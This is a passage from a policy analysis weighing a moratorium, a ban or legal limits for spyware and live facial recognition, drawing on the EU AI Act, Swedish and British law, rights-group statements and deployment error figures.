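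The experts did not expect the buyers to restrain themselves. Spyware is designed to be secret, so most victims never learn that they have grounds for complaint, and the agency that would have to investigate is often close to the one that did the hacking. In Mexico, the national transparency institute ordered the government to reveal the nature of its Pegasus contracts, but Kaye reported that investigations had still not clarified what happened. In Just Security's *Spyware Out of the Shadows*, Ní Aoláin's team likewise did not expect repressive governments to accept its rules, and directed the proposal at the democracies where many vendors choose to do business.

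### Objections to a halt

Kaye acknowledged that some states can build their own surveillance tools, and he limited his moratorium to privately developed ones. A halt would still affect well-resourced governments, because even they buy some of their tools, as Bromley and Maletta found. But a small state with no programmers of its own would lose access, while the largest intelligence services would keep much of what they have. A rich state can also hire people instead of buying software. Kaye described how former employees of the US National Security Agency joined a private company to help the United Arab Emirates spy on its political opponents.

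Vendors might also move to a country with looser rules. Ní Aoláin's team replied that companies like operating from stable democracies and want democratic customers. If most home countries and buyers joined one system, a vendor would probably rather stay inside it than trade only with outsiders. This is a fair argument for strict regulation but a much weaker one for a complete moratorium. A vendor that can't sell to anyone gains nothing by staying, unless it expects the halt to end soon on terms it can meet. Moving is also easy because the product is software, which a company can send electronically. Bromley and Maletta warn that smaller states may lack the digital forensics to police such transfers.

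Under a moratorium, police and intelligence agencies would lose a tool they sometimes use lawfully. Ní Aoláin accepted that spyware can help investigators disrupt terrorist violence and bring perpetrators to justice. NSO told the European Parliament that its customers use Pegasus against more than 12,000 people a year, some of whom are presumably dangerous. Kaye did not estimate how many investigations would suffer. The effect would depend on the moratorium's terms, because existing tools would keep working for a while under a halt on new sales but would be lost at once under a halt on use. Spyware's value in court is also open to doubt, because defence lawyers have grounds to challenge the evidence. Ní Aoláin's team pointed out that some tools let the user delete information or plant incriminating data and then hide the traces.

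The best alternative to a halt is better licensing. Bromley and Maletta argue that export controls and sanctions have already produced significant results. Licence applications create a record of who sells what to whom, officials can attach conditions to a sale, and prosecutors can charge a company that exports without permission. A moratorium would stop the applications and therefore the records. By 2025, 43 states had committed to using export controls against sales that might enable human rights violations. These states are home to 68% of the companies, and about 60 companies are based elsewhere.

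Bromley and Maletta also concede that the available guidelines for assessing exports do not explicitly address the human rights risks of these particular tools. Ní Aoláin's team complained that exporting states often only have to "consider" human rights, so an official can consider them and still approve the sale.

A moratorium and strict licensing may be closer in practice than the terms suggest. Amnesty International's *Towards a Global Moratorium on Targeted Surveillance Technology* describes a moratorium as a list of safeguards that states must put in place before they may sell, transfer or use the tools, and offers the Arms Trade Treaty as one model. A strict licensing system could require the same safeguards. The main difference is what happens while a buyer's safeguards are missing or in doubt. A moratorium blocks the sale, whereas most existing licensing rules allow it. The experts'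 position is stronger here because people outside the trade can rarely check what a buyer does. This justifies refusing every buyer without independent judicial control, but it is a weaker argument for refusing the rest.

### Chosen targets, mass surveillance and AI

Spyware is aimed at chosen targets, so it is not mass surveillance, which Kaye expressly excluded from his report. He did include facial recognition, citing Chinese cameras that reportedly single out Uighurs by their appearance.

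The difference between spyware and mass surveillance affects which safeguards can work. A judge can review the police's reasons for hacking a particular phone and refuse if they are poor, but cannot do this for each of the thousands of people who walk past a camera, because the police have no reason to suspect most of them. Spyware is far more intrusive for each person it affects, since it can expose private messages, photographs, contacts and movements. It also affects everyone who has written to the target, which is why Ní Aoláin wanted contacts excluded unless the user selected them.

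AI connects spyware and mass surveillance by making the data that either one collects easier to search. Ní Aoláin attributed the growth of mass surveillance to falling prices for technology and data storage, the spread of connected devices and faster computers. Agencies could then collect more than their staff could read. AI systems can search travel records, communications, social media and even health data, and flag people as suspects or future offenders. An agency could use the results to decide whose phone to hack next, then run the same software on that phone's contents. Ní Aoláin objected to searches or arrests based on an AI assessment alone, because a probability does not amount to reasonable suspicion.

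The rapporteurs who spoke in April 2026 warned that AI lets authorities target dissent "at a much larger scale and faster pace". In InDepthNews' *Constant digital monitoring is quieting public voices worldwide*, Romero warned that when data is kept without a clear justification, authorities can retrieve it at any moment to use against their critics. These warnings are about what authorities can do, and the secrecy that Kaye complained of makes it hard to know how often agencies do it.

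A halt on spyware sales would reduce the supply of data from phones, but it would not stop the analysis of surveillance data. The software used for that analysis is often general-purpose, so export officials have no short list of vendors to stop. Kaye's reasons for intervening at the point of sale are therefore much weaker for analysis software.

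## The case for a permanent ban

Supporters of a permanent ban on remote biometric recognition in public places think a moratorium would leave open a question they consider settled. The main statement of this view is the *Open letter calling for a global ban on biometric recognition technologies* (2021). Access Now, a digital rights organisation, drafted it with Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the network European Digital Rights (EDRi) and two other groups.

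The drafters conceded that a moratorium could allow time for gathering evidence and democratic debate, but they expected both to "only further demonstrate" that using the technology in public is incompatible with human rights. In her call three months later, Bachelet assumed that safeguards might eventually be good enough, whereas the drafters believed no technical or legal safeguard could ever fully remove the threat.

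That is a bold prediction about evidence nobody has gathered yet. It is reasonable only if the objection doesn't depend on error rates or crime figures, and most of the objection doesn't.

Later that June, the EU's data protection authorities reached a similar conclusion on more legal grounds. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. Their *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) on the draft AI Act called for a general ban on the automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces. They could not see how the practice would meet the tests of necessity and proportionality. The opinion was only advisory, but it showed that the regulators who enforce data protection safeguards did not think safeguards would be enough.

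### Being identifiable everywhere

The argument begins with anonymity. Hundreds of strangers may see a person cross a city, but hardly any of them know who it is. The drafters argued that people's rights suffer as long as somebody can instantly identify, single out or track them in public. Even the thought that the cameras might be running can discourage people from exercising their rights. In *EDPB & EDPS call for ban on use of AI* (2021), the heads of the two EU bodies called the technology "the end of anonymity in those places".

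EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* (2023) describes the process as many-to-many matching even when police are looking for only one person, because the software has to scan every passer-by. Police in several EU countries replied that they delete the data of people who don't match. The EDPB rejected this defence in draft guidelines for police, which EDRi (2022) quoted with approval, saying that a scan interferes with a person's rights even if the system deletes the template immediately.

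Not every interference is a violation, though, and a scan that takes a fraction of a second and leaves no record interferes only slightly. The best reply is that people on the street cannot tell such a scan from one that keeps everything. Remote recognition needs no cooperation from the people it scans, and the EDPB and EDPS considered the problem of properly informing them to be unsolved.

### Why better accuracy could make the harm worse

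Bachelet made accuracy one of her conditions for lifting a moratorium. The open letter takes almost the opposite view. It accepts that facial recognition is less accurate for people with darker skin and that more varied training data might help, but argues that improving the systems this way would "only perfect them as instruments of surveillance".

Suppose a government films a demonstration of 5,000 people and compares their faces with a national identity database. If the software recognises half the crowd, each demonstrator has a fair chance of remaining unknown, but software that recognises everyone removes that chance. The weaker system's errors give the demonstrators some protection, but they harm anyone it mistakes for someone else.

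The argument that accuracy increases harm is weaker for a short watchlist. At the railway station in the earlier example, better software would lead officers to stop fewer innocent travellers and would give them no new information about the rest. It would also prevent some of the wrongful arrests that the drafters cited from the United States, Argentina and Brazil. The argument holds when the database is large or the operator is abusive, so it also has to assume that watchlists grow and that careful operators do not stay in charge.

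Campaigners also have a tactical reason to play down errors. ARTICLE 19 (2024), which interviewed rights groups in several countries, reported warnings against arguing from inaccuracy alone, because that implies the technology would be acceptable once the errors were fixed.

### Cameras that outlast a government

A promise to search only for violent criminals restrains, at most, the government that makes it, and the next government inherits the cameras, databases and contracts. The drafters expected the mere existence of these tools to encourage function creep, and wanted to stop the tools' use before the infrastructure became permanent.

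EDRi warned that retrospective recognition, which is run on old footage, lets authorities "turn back the clock" and identify journalists or people seeking reproductive healthcare months after a camera filmed them. OHCHR noted in 2021 that stored personal data can be exploited in ways nobody envisaged when it was collected.

There are signs of such expansion. In Reclaim Your Face's *France becomes the first European country to legalise biometric surveillance*, campaigners accused the French government of using the Olympics as a pretext to legalise video analysis software it had long wanted. According to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*, the British government has asked the public whether police should be able to search passport and driving licence photographs. People supplied those photographs to travel and drive. Neither case proves that every system expands, but the British one shows that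 a government may need to build very little, because the photographs already exist.

A ban can fail in the same way, because a later government can repeal it. ARTICLE 19 noted that several American cities banned the technology and some later reversed the decision. A ban makes the technology's return slower and more visible only if it also keeps the equipment out, and a city full of ordinary cameras may need only new software. The drafters seem to have recognised this, since they wanted governments to stop funding and buying the technology for mass surveillance, and companies to stop producing it for that purpose.

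### Limits that outsiders cannot check

Legal limits need enforcement, and the drafters did not believe that any oversight could prevent abuse. The EDPB and EDPS objected more specifically to the draft AI Act, which allowed police to use live recognition in listed exceptional cases, including to look for certain suspects. The two bodies argued that the number of suspects will almost always be "high enough" to justify running the system continuously. The exception can then become routine without any officer breaking a rule. In its 2022 draft guidelines, which EDRi quoted, the EDPB concluded that the technology lends itself so easily to mass surveillance that "no reliable means of restriction" exist.

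Outsiders also tend to learn about deployments late. ARTICLE 19 found that rights groups from Britain to India have discovered them afterwards or read about them in the newspapers. AlgorithmWatch's *Remote biometric identification is a colonial boomerang* reports that police in Sweden, France and Slovenia used biometric recognition before asking for permission. Private systems may be even harder to follow. The drafters described facial recognition companies that share lists of "suspicious" people among many clients. Untrained staff choose the names, and people on the list can face discrimination in every shop that uses it.

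A ban is easier to enforce than limits on use, except against a secretive agency, which could break either just as quietly. An inspector who finds the software running has found a violation of the ban, whereas under limits the inspector would also have to examine the watchlist, the authorisation, the threshold and the deletion records.

### What the ban would cover

EDRi, which wants a ban without exceptions, gives the clearest account of where it would apply.

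| Use | Under EDRi's proposed ban |
|---|---|
| Police cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist | Banned |
| Software that later identifies people in a video of a public protest | Banned |
| Shop cameras that identify customers | Banned |
| Ceiling cameras at an airport that scan everyone to find passengers who registered in advance | Banned |
| An airport kiosk that scans only the registered passenger standing at it | Outside the ban, but subject to data protection law |
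| Unlocking one's own phone with one's face | Outside the ban, but subject to data protection law |

The ban treats live and retrospective recognition alike because a delay does not make people anonymous again. A protester has much the same reason to stay at home whether they expect police to search the footage today or next week. The EDPB and EDPS added that a system can identify thousands of people within hours, so it is unclear what delay would count as significant. They saw use by private security as the same threat to privacy as use by police.

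Phone unlocking is outside the ban because the owner controls the comparison and the template stays on the device. The open letter mainly targets one-to-many matching, though it warns that one-to-one systems can also be dangerous if they create large central databases that others can reuse. The joint opinion is less precisely worded. Read literally, its ban on "any use" of automated recognition in public "in any context" would stop someone unlocking a phone in a park. The two bodies can't have intended this, since their whole argument concerns identification at a distance.

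It is harder to say whether a ban would cover police searches that compare a single face, such as one from a doorbell video, with arrest photographs. The software scans no bystanders, so the many-to-many objection does not apply. The drafters did not discuss this case directly, but they wanted courts to exclude evidence derived from the technology, which would remove much of the reason for the search. British police already run such searches routinely, so a parliament that adopted a ban would have to decide whether to allow them.

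### The missing child

A ban would rule out some uses that almost everyone would welcome. Biometric Update reported that negotiators on the AI Act proposed letting police use live recognition to search for potential victims of crime, "including missing children".

ARTICLE 19 opposed even an exception for finding a missing child, arguing that calling such a search exceptional hides how much surveillance it requires. If nobody knows where the child is, cameras have to be in place across the city before the child disappears, and they have to scan everyone, including other children. ARTICLE 19 also argued that this is neither the only way to look for a child nor the least intrusive. It wanted those seeking an exemption to prove that a ban would harm public safety and that no less intrusive method would work. EDRi compared any exception, however small, to drilling a hole in a bucket.

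This argument is good against a permanent network but much weaker against a police van that spends one afternoon outside a station where officers expect the child to arrive. Banning the van could mean that police find the child later or not at all. The open letter avoids this problem by asserting that police already have enough resources to keep people safe. A more candid defence would be that the loss is real but rare, and that a state cannot permit the van without also making the network easier to build.

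ARTICLE 19 has since accepted a version of the exception, at least for Britain. The *Joint statement on facial recognition technology* (Big Brother Watch, 2026), which ARTICLE 19 and ten other groups published in June 2026, would let police use live recognition to find high-risk missing people. Officers would first have to exhaust more targeted methods, such as searching the area where the person was last seen, and have reasonable grounds to expect the person to be at the chosen location. A judge or independent authority would have to approve the deployment beforehand, or within 24 hours in an emergency. Under these terms, police could use a camera van but not a camera network.

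### Whether asking for a ban wins less

Some campaigners who would like a ban think it is a mistake to ask for one. One told ARTICLE 19 that the demand can be "the end of the conversation", after which officials stop consulting the group and write the rules without it. Others feared that it would provoke a permissive law, especially where the state had already paid for the equipment. A moratorium can keep the discussion open. Access Now, which helped draft the ban letter, joined more than 40 groups in asking for a federal moratorium in the United States. It preferred a ban, but wrote in *Civil society to Biden administration* that "a moratorium is better than nothing".

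Past campaigns do not show that milder demands achieve more. San Francisco banned city agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, and Oakland, Boston and other American cities adopted their own bans, though many included exemptions. In the EU, groups sought a full ban for years and won one that covers only some live uses by police, according to the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2024). EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* still counts it as a gain that the law now accepts that some uses of AI must be banned, which industry had resisted. In Britain, 65 parliamentarians and 31 organisations asked only for an "immediate stop" to live facial recognition, according to Big Brother Watch's *65 parliamentarians call for “immediate stop” to live facial recognition surveillance*, but police kept expanding its use.

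These cases cannot settle the question, because campaigners choose their demands to suit the place. If they ask for a ban where the council is sympathetic and a pause where it is not, requests for bans will look more effective than they are.

### How rights groups word the demand now

Many groups now speak of red lines. In July 2026, before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) called for such lines, in the form of enforceable prohibitions on AI uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights. The organisation distinguishes harms that better design or oversight can reduce from harms inherent in a system's purpose, for which "no safeguard is sufficient". It puts biometric mass surveillance in the second group, with social scoring, predictive policing and systems built to manipulate people. It also argues that red lines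 would create no new obligations, because human rights law already requires states to restrict practices they cannot show to be necessary, proportionate and lawful.

This wording may attract more governments than the 2021 letter, but it is also easier to evade. The 2021 letter named a technique and the places where nobody should use it. A government that describes its deployments as targeted could endorse a red line against "biometric mass surveillance" without turning off any cameras. Global Partners Digital asks governments to help define the scope of the red lines, so the hardest part of the negotiation is still to come.

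Elsewhere, campaigners still demand an outright ban. In New York, a coalition of 27 organisations, including Amnesty, supports four state bills against facial recognition by police, landlords, schools and businesses open to the public, according to Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*. Madison Square Garden, a Manhattan arena, has used the technology to turn lawyers away.

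British groups have moved furthest from the 2021 position. Big Brother Watch, Liberty and Statewatch signed Access Now's *Ban Biometric Surveillance*, but they also signed the June 2026 statement, which would permit live recognition to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find missing people, victims of kidnapping or trafficking, and adults suspected of crimes likely to bring at least four years in prison. The signatories called these recommendations "pragmatic" and described them as the minimum for a police bill that the government had already announced. Many of them still believed that facial recognition poses unacceptable risks in many contexts.

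Two months later, the same three groups joined others in asking Nottinghamshire Police to halt its planned use of live recognition (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*). A group can, without contradicting itself, prefer a ban, seek a halt while no specific law exists, and try to narrow a law it can't prevent. But ministers can now cite the June statement as evidence that some groups that signed the call for a ban would accept live recognition within strict limits.

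## The case for permitting use under legal limits

Governments that let police use live facial recognition generally accept that it intrudes on privacy. They argue that it finds people police have good reason to look for, and that a law can keep the intrusion within limits. Jurisdictions disagree on how strict those limits should be. The EU's AI Act prohibits police from using live recognition, with exceptions mostly for finding one particular person. In England and Wales, police can search a crowd for thousands of people at once, and Parliament has not yet passed a specific law about it.

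### What police gain

Someone wanted for rape may have left the address that police have on file. Officers can visit relatives or wait for the suspect to turn up in another investigation, but both take time and may fail. A facial recognition camera outside a busy station compares every face with the whole watchlist, which no officer could memorise. If there is a warrant for the person's arrest, a judge has already decided that police should find them.

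In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, credits fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, with 173 arrests in six months. A policing official quoted in the announcement said such technologies leave officers more time to protect victims. The announcement gives no figure for the time saved, and officers also have to run the cameras and check the alerts. Still, watching one station entrance plausibly takes less work than visiting hundreds of old addresses.

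The benefit of facial recognition is clearest when a missing person is at risk of harm and police may have only a few hours to find them alive. Nottinghamshire Police announced its own deployment in July 2026 and said it would use the technology to "safeguard vulnerable people" as well as to identify criminals, according to the Nottinghamshire Police and Crime Commissioner's *Police deploy facial recognition technology to help identify criminals* (2026).

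British police have also begun to use live recognition to supervise people they are not trying to arrest. The Home Office reports that at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven who had breached court orders or notification requirements. Police would say that such checks make offenders keep to their conditions. But checking compliance is very different from looking for a fugitive, and the police reported no breach by the other 79.

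MPs on the Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry on 25 November into whether new policing technologies, including live recognition, deliver the benefits their supporters intended (*New inquiry*, 2026).

### Why a permit might protect people better than a ban

Supporters of regulated use can also argue from human rights. If police break a ban in secret, they leave no permit, official watchlist or published result for anyone to examine. Under a permit system, they must record whom they are looking for and why, and a judge, regulator or defence lawyer can later check the record. Bromley and Maletta defend export licensing for spyware on similar grounds. A lawful route also gives a detective with an urgent case less reason to try an unapproved app.

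AlgorithmWatch found unauthorised use in Sweden, France and Slovenia, which suggests that police do not always wait for permission. This only partly supports the case for permitting use under legal limits, because a force that ignores one legal requirement may ignore the next. Permits probably work best with police who are impatient but broadly law-abiding, and would do little to restrain a government that wanted to track its opponents.

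Another advantage is flexibility. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, recommends that Parliament put general rules, key safeguards and oversight in an act and leave the details to secondary legislation, which is easier to update. Rights groups see this flexibility as a danger. In their joint statement of June 2026, published by Big Brother Watch, they insist on putting the safeguards in the act itself because ministers can easily amend a code of practice.

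### How the EU AI Act restricts live recognition

In June 2023 the European Parliament supported a full ban on real-time biometric surveillance. It accepted exceptions for police that December, after three days of negotiations, according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU*. The resulting prohibition, article 5(1)(h) of the EU AI Act, has applied since February 2025.

The EU AI Act's prohibition on remote biometric identification is narrower than often assumed. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that it applies only if a system identifies people remotely, works in real time, covers a publicly accessible space and serves law enforcement. It does not cover a shop that scans customers on its own behalf to catch thieves, although the Act's rules for high-risk AI and data protection law still apply. Police cannot avoid the prohibition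 by adding a short delay to the software.

A police force that wants to use an exception has to go through several steps:

1. Its country must first pass a law that adopts some or all of the exceptions. Without one, the prohibition has no exceptions there.
2. The force needs one of three purposes. It may search for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. It may try to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. Or it may look for someone in order to investigate, prosecute or punish an offence on the Act's list, if that offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.
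3. The force assesses how the system could affect fundamental rights and registers it in an EU database. In an emergency it may register the system afterwards.
4. A court or an independent authority approves the particular use in advance. If the matter is too urgent for that, police may start at once but must request approval within 24 hours.
5. The force keeps to a limited time and area. Unless it is dealing with a terrorist threat, it may only look for specific individuals.
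6. Two trained people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.
7. The force notifies the national data protection authority and the market surveillance authority of each use.

The offences on the list range from murder and rape to drug trafficking and environmental crime. Since the four-year threshold applies to the maximum sentence, a suspect who would probably receive a few months can still qualify. The Future of Privacy Forum also warns that the prohibition may work differently between countries, because each state defines its own crimes and chooses its own exceptions.

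### Stored images and national security

The Act is much more lenient about retrospective recognition, which it classes as high-risk but does not prohibit. Police searching stored footage for a known suspect will need approval from a court or administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours. They will not need approval to initially identify a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. That exemption covers one of the most common uses, identifying an unknown burglar from a picture. The Act will also forbid untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person.

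None of these duties apply yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk biometric systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The prohibition on live recognition stayed in force, as the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows.

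In a guide written before the postponement, EDRi argued that retrospective police use was effectively banned until states had updated their laws to meet the Act's conditions. This is doubtful, because those conditions have not yet taken effect. Until they do, police have to rely on national law and on the EU's separate data protection rules for law enforcement, which allow biometric identification only where strictly necessary.

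The Act's largest gap is national security. It does not apply to AI systems that a state uses exclusively for that purpose, whichever agency operates them. If police also used such a system against ordinary crime, the Act would apply. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* noted that the Act leaves member states to balance security against rights themselves. A government that regards protesters as a security threat therefore has a reason to keep a separate system for watching them, and courts would have to decide whether that system was really used only for national security.

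### Sweden and Hungary

A Swedish law adopting the exceptions took effect on 1 July 2026. Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition* placed Sweden among a growing number of European states that authorise police use, though some follow the Act more closely than others.

The Swedish law, *Lag om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande ändamål* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026), is stricter in places than the Act requires. For example, police may search for a missing person only if they suspect that the person is the victim of a crime. Every permit must specify the person sought, the purpose, the period and the area. It can last at most a month, and the area must be no larger than absolutely necessary. If police start without a permit and the court or prosecutor then refuses one, the police must stop and delete the data.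 In criminal investigations, police must usually notify the person they found, though secrecy rules can delay or prevent this.

In Sweden, the force in the earlier railway station example would need up to 3,000 permits for its watchlist of 3,000 people. It could not obtain many of them, because some of the warrants would be for minor offences. Sweden therefore permits live recognition but rules out the usual British deployment.

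The approval process is weaker than the limits. A court decides whether to allow use when police are investigating a crime, but a prosecutor decides when they want to prevent one or find a convicted person. The court procedure is in writing. The lawyers who represent the public's privacy interests in Swedish cases about secret surveillance have no role, so nobody argues for the privacy of passers-by.

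In March 2025 Hungary extended police facial recognition to every kind of infraction, including jaywalking and attending a banned Pride march, according to ECNL's *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act*. These infractions are far less serious than those on the Act's list of serious crimes. The Hungarian system compares still images, so the government could call it retrospective. Liberties, a European civil liberties network, argued that police have a direct connection to the system and could identify people during a protest, which would make it real-time. If the system is real-time, it violates a prohibition already in force, whereas the Act's specific rules for retrospective systems do not start until December 2027.

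### Britain's use of the technology before a law

In July 2019 a House of Commons committee called for a moratorium on live facial recognition, but police kept using it. According to Computer Weekly, the Home Office consistently maintained that a "comprehensive" legal framework already existed. As late as June 2026, the policing minister Sarah Jones pointed to data protection, equality and human rights laws, a surveillance camera code and the College of Policing's guidance in a written parliamentary answer, *Police* (Jones, 2026). By November the Home Office itself described the existing rules as a "vast patchwork system" in need of clear and consistent laws, as critics had rightly argued.

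Meanwhile the technology spread. Statewatch's *England* reported that at least four regional forces (Cambridgeshire, Hampshire, Norfolk and Thames Valley) used it for the first time within six months. The government spent £11 million to triple the number of camera vans available to police. In January 2026, it announced a major expansion while a public consultation on the law was still open. Liberty (2026), a British civil liberties group, accused the government of undermining its own consultation.

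This history supports arguments on both sides. If ministers had accepted the committee's moratorium and then been just as slow to legislate, police would have gone without live recognition for more than seven years. But ministers had little reason to hurry while police could already use the cameras. Under a moratorium, the police would have pressed for a law. Scotland may show whether this works, since its government intends to establish that live recognition is lawful before police use it, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026).

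The government's plan for England and Wales, published on 4 November 2026, would create an independent watchdog, require testing for bias and introduce separate codes of practice for police and businesses. In extreme cases, the watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) states that the framework should also support the adoption of new surveillance technologies, so that police can use more of them under rules.

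William Webster, the independent commissioner who oversees police biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the direction but found important details missing. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, which safeguards would be in the act and which in the code, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources.

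### The minimum protections that rights groups want

The eleven groups behind the June statement had already proposed answers to several of these questions. They want a senior officer to prepare the case for each deployment and a judge or independent authority to approve it. Police could not put sketches or other composite images on a watchlist. When looking for suspects or missing people, they would have to keep deployments away from schools, places of worship, health centres, polling stations and protests.

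The groups would also restrict retrospective searches, which the AI Act regulates lightly. Police could run them only for adults suspected of serious crimes, and only against lawfully held custody photographs, not passport or driving licence databases. This would end many searches that British police now run, including those to identify a victim or witness.

| | Sweden's law | Rights groups' minimum, June 2026 | Home Office plan, November 2026 |
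|---|---|---|---|
| Suspects police may look for | A named person suspected of a listed crime with a possible sentence of four years or more | Adults who could expect a sentence of at least four years | Wanted people, if the use is proportionate and based on intelligence |
| Link to the place | An area no larger than absolutely necessary | Reasonable grounds to believe that each person will be there | Officers believe that wanted people could be there |
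| Outside approval | Prosecutor or court | Judge or independent authority | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Later checks | Authorities receive notice of each use | Quarterly publication of results and a watchdog that can seek an injunction | A watchdog that can seek an injunction |

The groups described their proposals as comparable to European law, but the proposals set a stricter sentencing threshold. Swedish law requires only that the crime could bring four years in prison, whereas the groups would consider what sentence the particular suspect could reasonably expect. The difference between "will be there" and "could be there" matters even more. Wanted people could be almost anywhere in a large city on any day, so the government's "could be there" wording might rule out very little.

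### Negotiating a law and asking for a halt

On 19 August 2026, eight groups, five of which had signed the June statement, asked Nottinghamshire Police to halt its plans. The force had described a watchlist of people suspected of serious crimes such as robbery and sexual offences. But the groups' letter, published by Open Rights Group (2026), cited news reports that police might also use the cameras against antisocial behaviour by young people and already had a watchlist that included children as young as 11. Many of these children were reportedly known to the police, who could probably find them without scanning a city centre. In *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had also raised concerns with the Home Secretary about the technology's use on children.

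The letter asks for a local moratorium, with the force stopping "at least until Parliament has legislated" and sufficient safeguards are in place. On its own, "sufficient safeguards" would be as vague as the UN office's "adequate safeguards", but the June statement sets out in six pages what most of the signatories would consider the minimum. Together, the two documents form a more precise moratorium proposal than anything the UN has published.

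The requests differ mainly because the recipients have different powers. A detective superintendent can decide not to send out the van, but legislation is up to ministers, who had already said they would write it. The Nottinghamshire plan, as reported, would also have failed the June test, which allows police to look for suspects only if they are adults, so the groups' request to the force was consistent with what they had just told ministers they could accept.

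Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* asks for a halt to the rollout and, if the government expands use anyway, for stringent limits. It also warns against copying the EU's safeguards, which it describes as "at best vague and at worst circumventable".

The combined position will be harder to maintain once the bill passes. If Parliament adopts the Home Office's wording, police can reply that the legal vacuum has gone, and the groups will have to argue that the new safeguards are insufficient. That is a weaker argument when police are acting under a recent act of Parliament, and it divides groups that want better rules from those that would oppose the cameras under any rules. But such alliances can survive. At least twelve organisations in Scotland signed a joint statement, published by Big Brother Watch, that says they "hold differing views" on live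 recognition.

### Whether the exceptions justify building the whole system

EDRi and ARTICLE 19 have a more basic objection to legal limits. They argue that even a narrow exception, such as one for missing children, gives the state a reason to build everything it would need for general surveillance.

Swedish policy fits this prediction rather well. In slides for a November 2025 press conference, the justice ministry gave a target of at least 5,000 police cameras by the end of 2027 (Justitiedepartementet, 2025). It noted that municipalities no longer needed a permit for camera surveillance and presented facial recognition as the next part of the "offensive". In Britain, Webster expects facial recognition to become part of existing camera networks, body-worn video and drones.

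Governments can answer that police want cameras for other reasons, such as recording evidence, and would install many of them anyway. On this view, the important limits are on when police may turn on the matching software. Swedish police may do so only for a named person, in a limited area and for no more than a month. The British government relies more on its planned watchdog and on the requirement that every use be proportionate.

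The Swedish answer is stronger, but the law does not cap the number of permits in force at once. If police held 200 permits for central Stockholm, the cameras there could scan everyone continuously while each search remained lawful. This is the continuous use that the EDPB and EDPS warned about. Because police have to report each use, the data protection authority could notice the pattern. The British answer offers less protection against continuous scanning, especially if fixed cameras like those in Croydon replace vans that leave at the end of the day.

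Neither country can bind a later parliament. In Sweden, the Green Party's Riksdag motion *med anledning av prop. 2025/26:150* proposed a partial remedy by asking for a time limit on the law and an evaluation of how police used it. Permission would have lapsed unless parliament renewed it, so the police would have had to justify keeping the system, much as they would under a moratorium. Parliament passed the law without an expiry date.

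## Can safeguards remove the harm? What the evidence shows

Whether permits, watchdogs and bias tests are enough depends on which harm they are meant to prevent. Better software and careful officers should reduce the number of people police stop by mistake, but better software also makes it easier for a government to find anyone it wants to find. Police forces mostly publish error rates, while campaigners mostly describe what happens to protesters, so the two sides are often discussing different harms.

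### How often the software is wrong

NIST, the US standards institute, ranks facial recognition algorithms by testing them on the same sets of photographs. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a biometrics company, reported in August that it had come first in NIST's largest one-to-many test, with a gallery of 12 million people. It also said its errors on visa and border photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

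A company chooses which results to advertise, and a buyer can't work out from a 40% fall how many errors remain. But in workshop slides, Grother, a NIST scientist, traced one American developer's algorithms from 2017 to 2026 and described "broad durable gains". He also warned of the risk from old algorithms. A police force that bought its software years ago may see little of the improvement shown in this year's rankings.

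NIST's tests are good for comparing products, but police deployments better show how the technology performs on the street. Western Australia Police's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the results of a five-month trial that ended in October 2026. For London, the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports a year's false alerts, and the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) counts the arrests. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* gives the results for the fixed cameras in Croydon. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports on a separate trial by London's rail police.

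| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests | Faces scanned per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, 2026 | 1,380,882 | 9 | 122 | About 11,300 |
| London, year to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | 962 | About 3,100 |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | Over 470,000 | 1 | 173 | About 2,700 |
| London railways | Over 500,000 | 1 | 0 | No arrests |

In 2020 Bachelet warned that cameras scanning a large crowd could wrongly flag hundreds of people. None of these deployments wrongly flagged close to that many. Anyone who argues mainly from the number of false alerts in live recognition is relying on old evidence.

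The figures have gaps. The system does not record the faces it misses, so nobody knows how many people on the watchlists walked past unrecognised. Police also decide which alerts were false. In Western Australia, the system generated 292 alerts, but the published outcomes (arrests, contacts with registered sex offenders, welfare checks and incorrect alerts) add up to 287. At least five alerts therefore had outcomes that the police did not list.

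### Why a tiny error rate can mean many wrong alerts

Western Australia Police calculated their error rate as 0.00065% by dividing nine incorrect alerts by 1,380,882 faces. Civil Liberties Australia disputes this method, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian.

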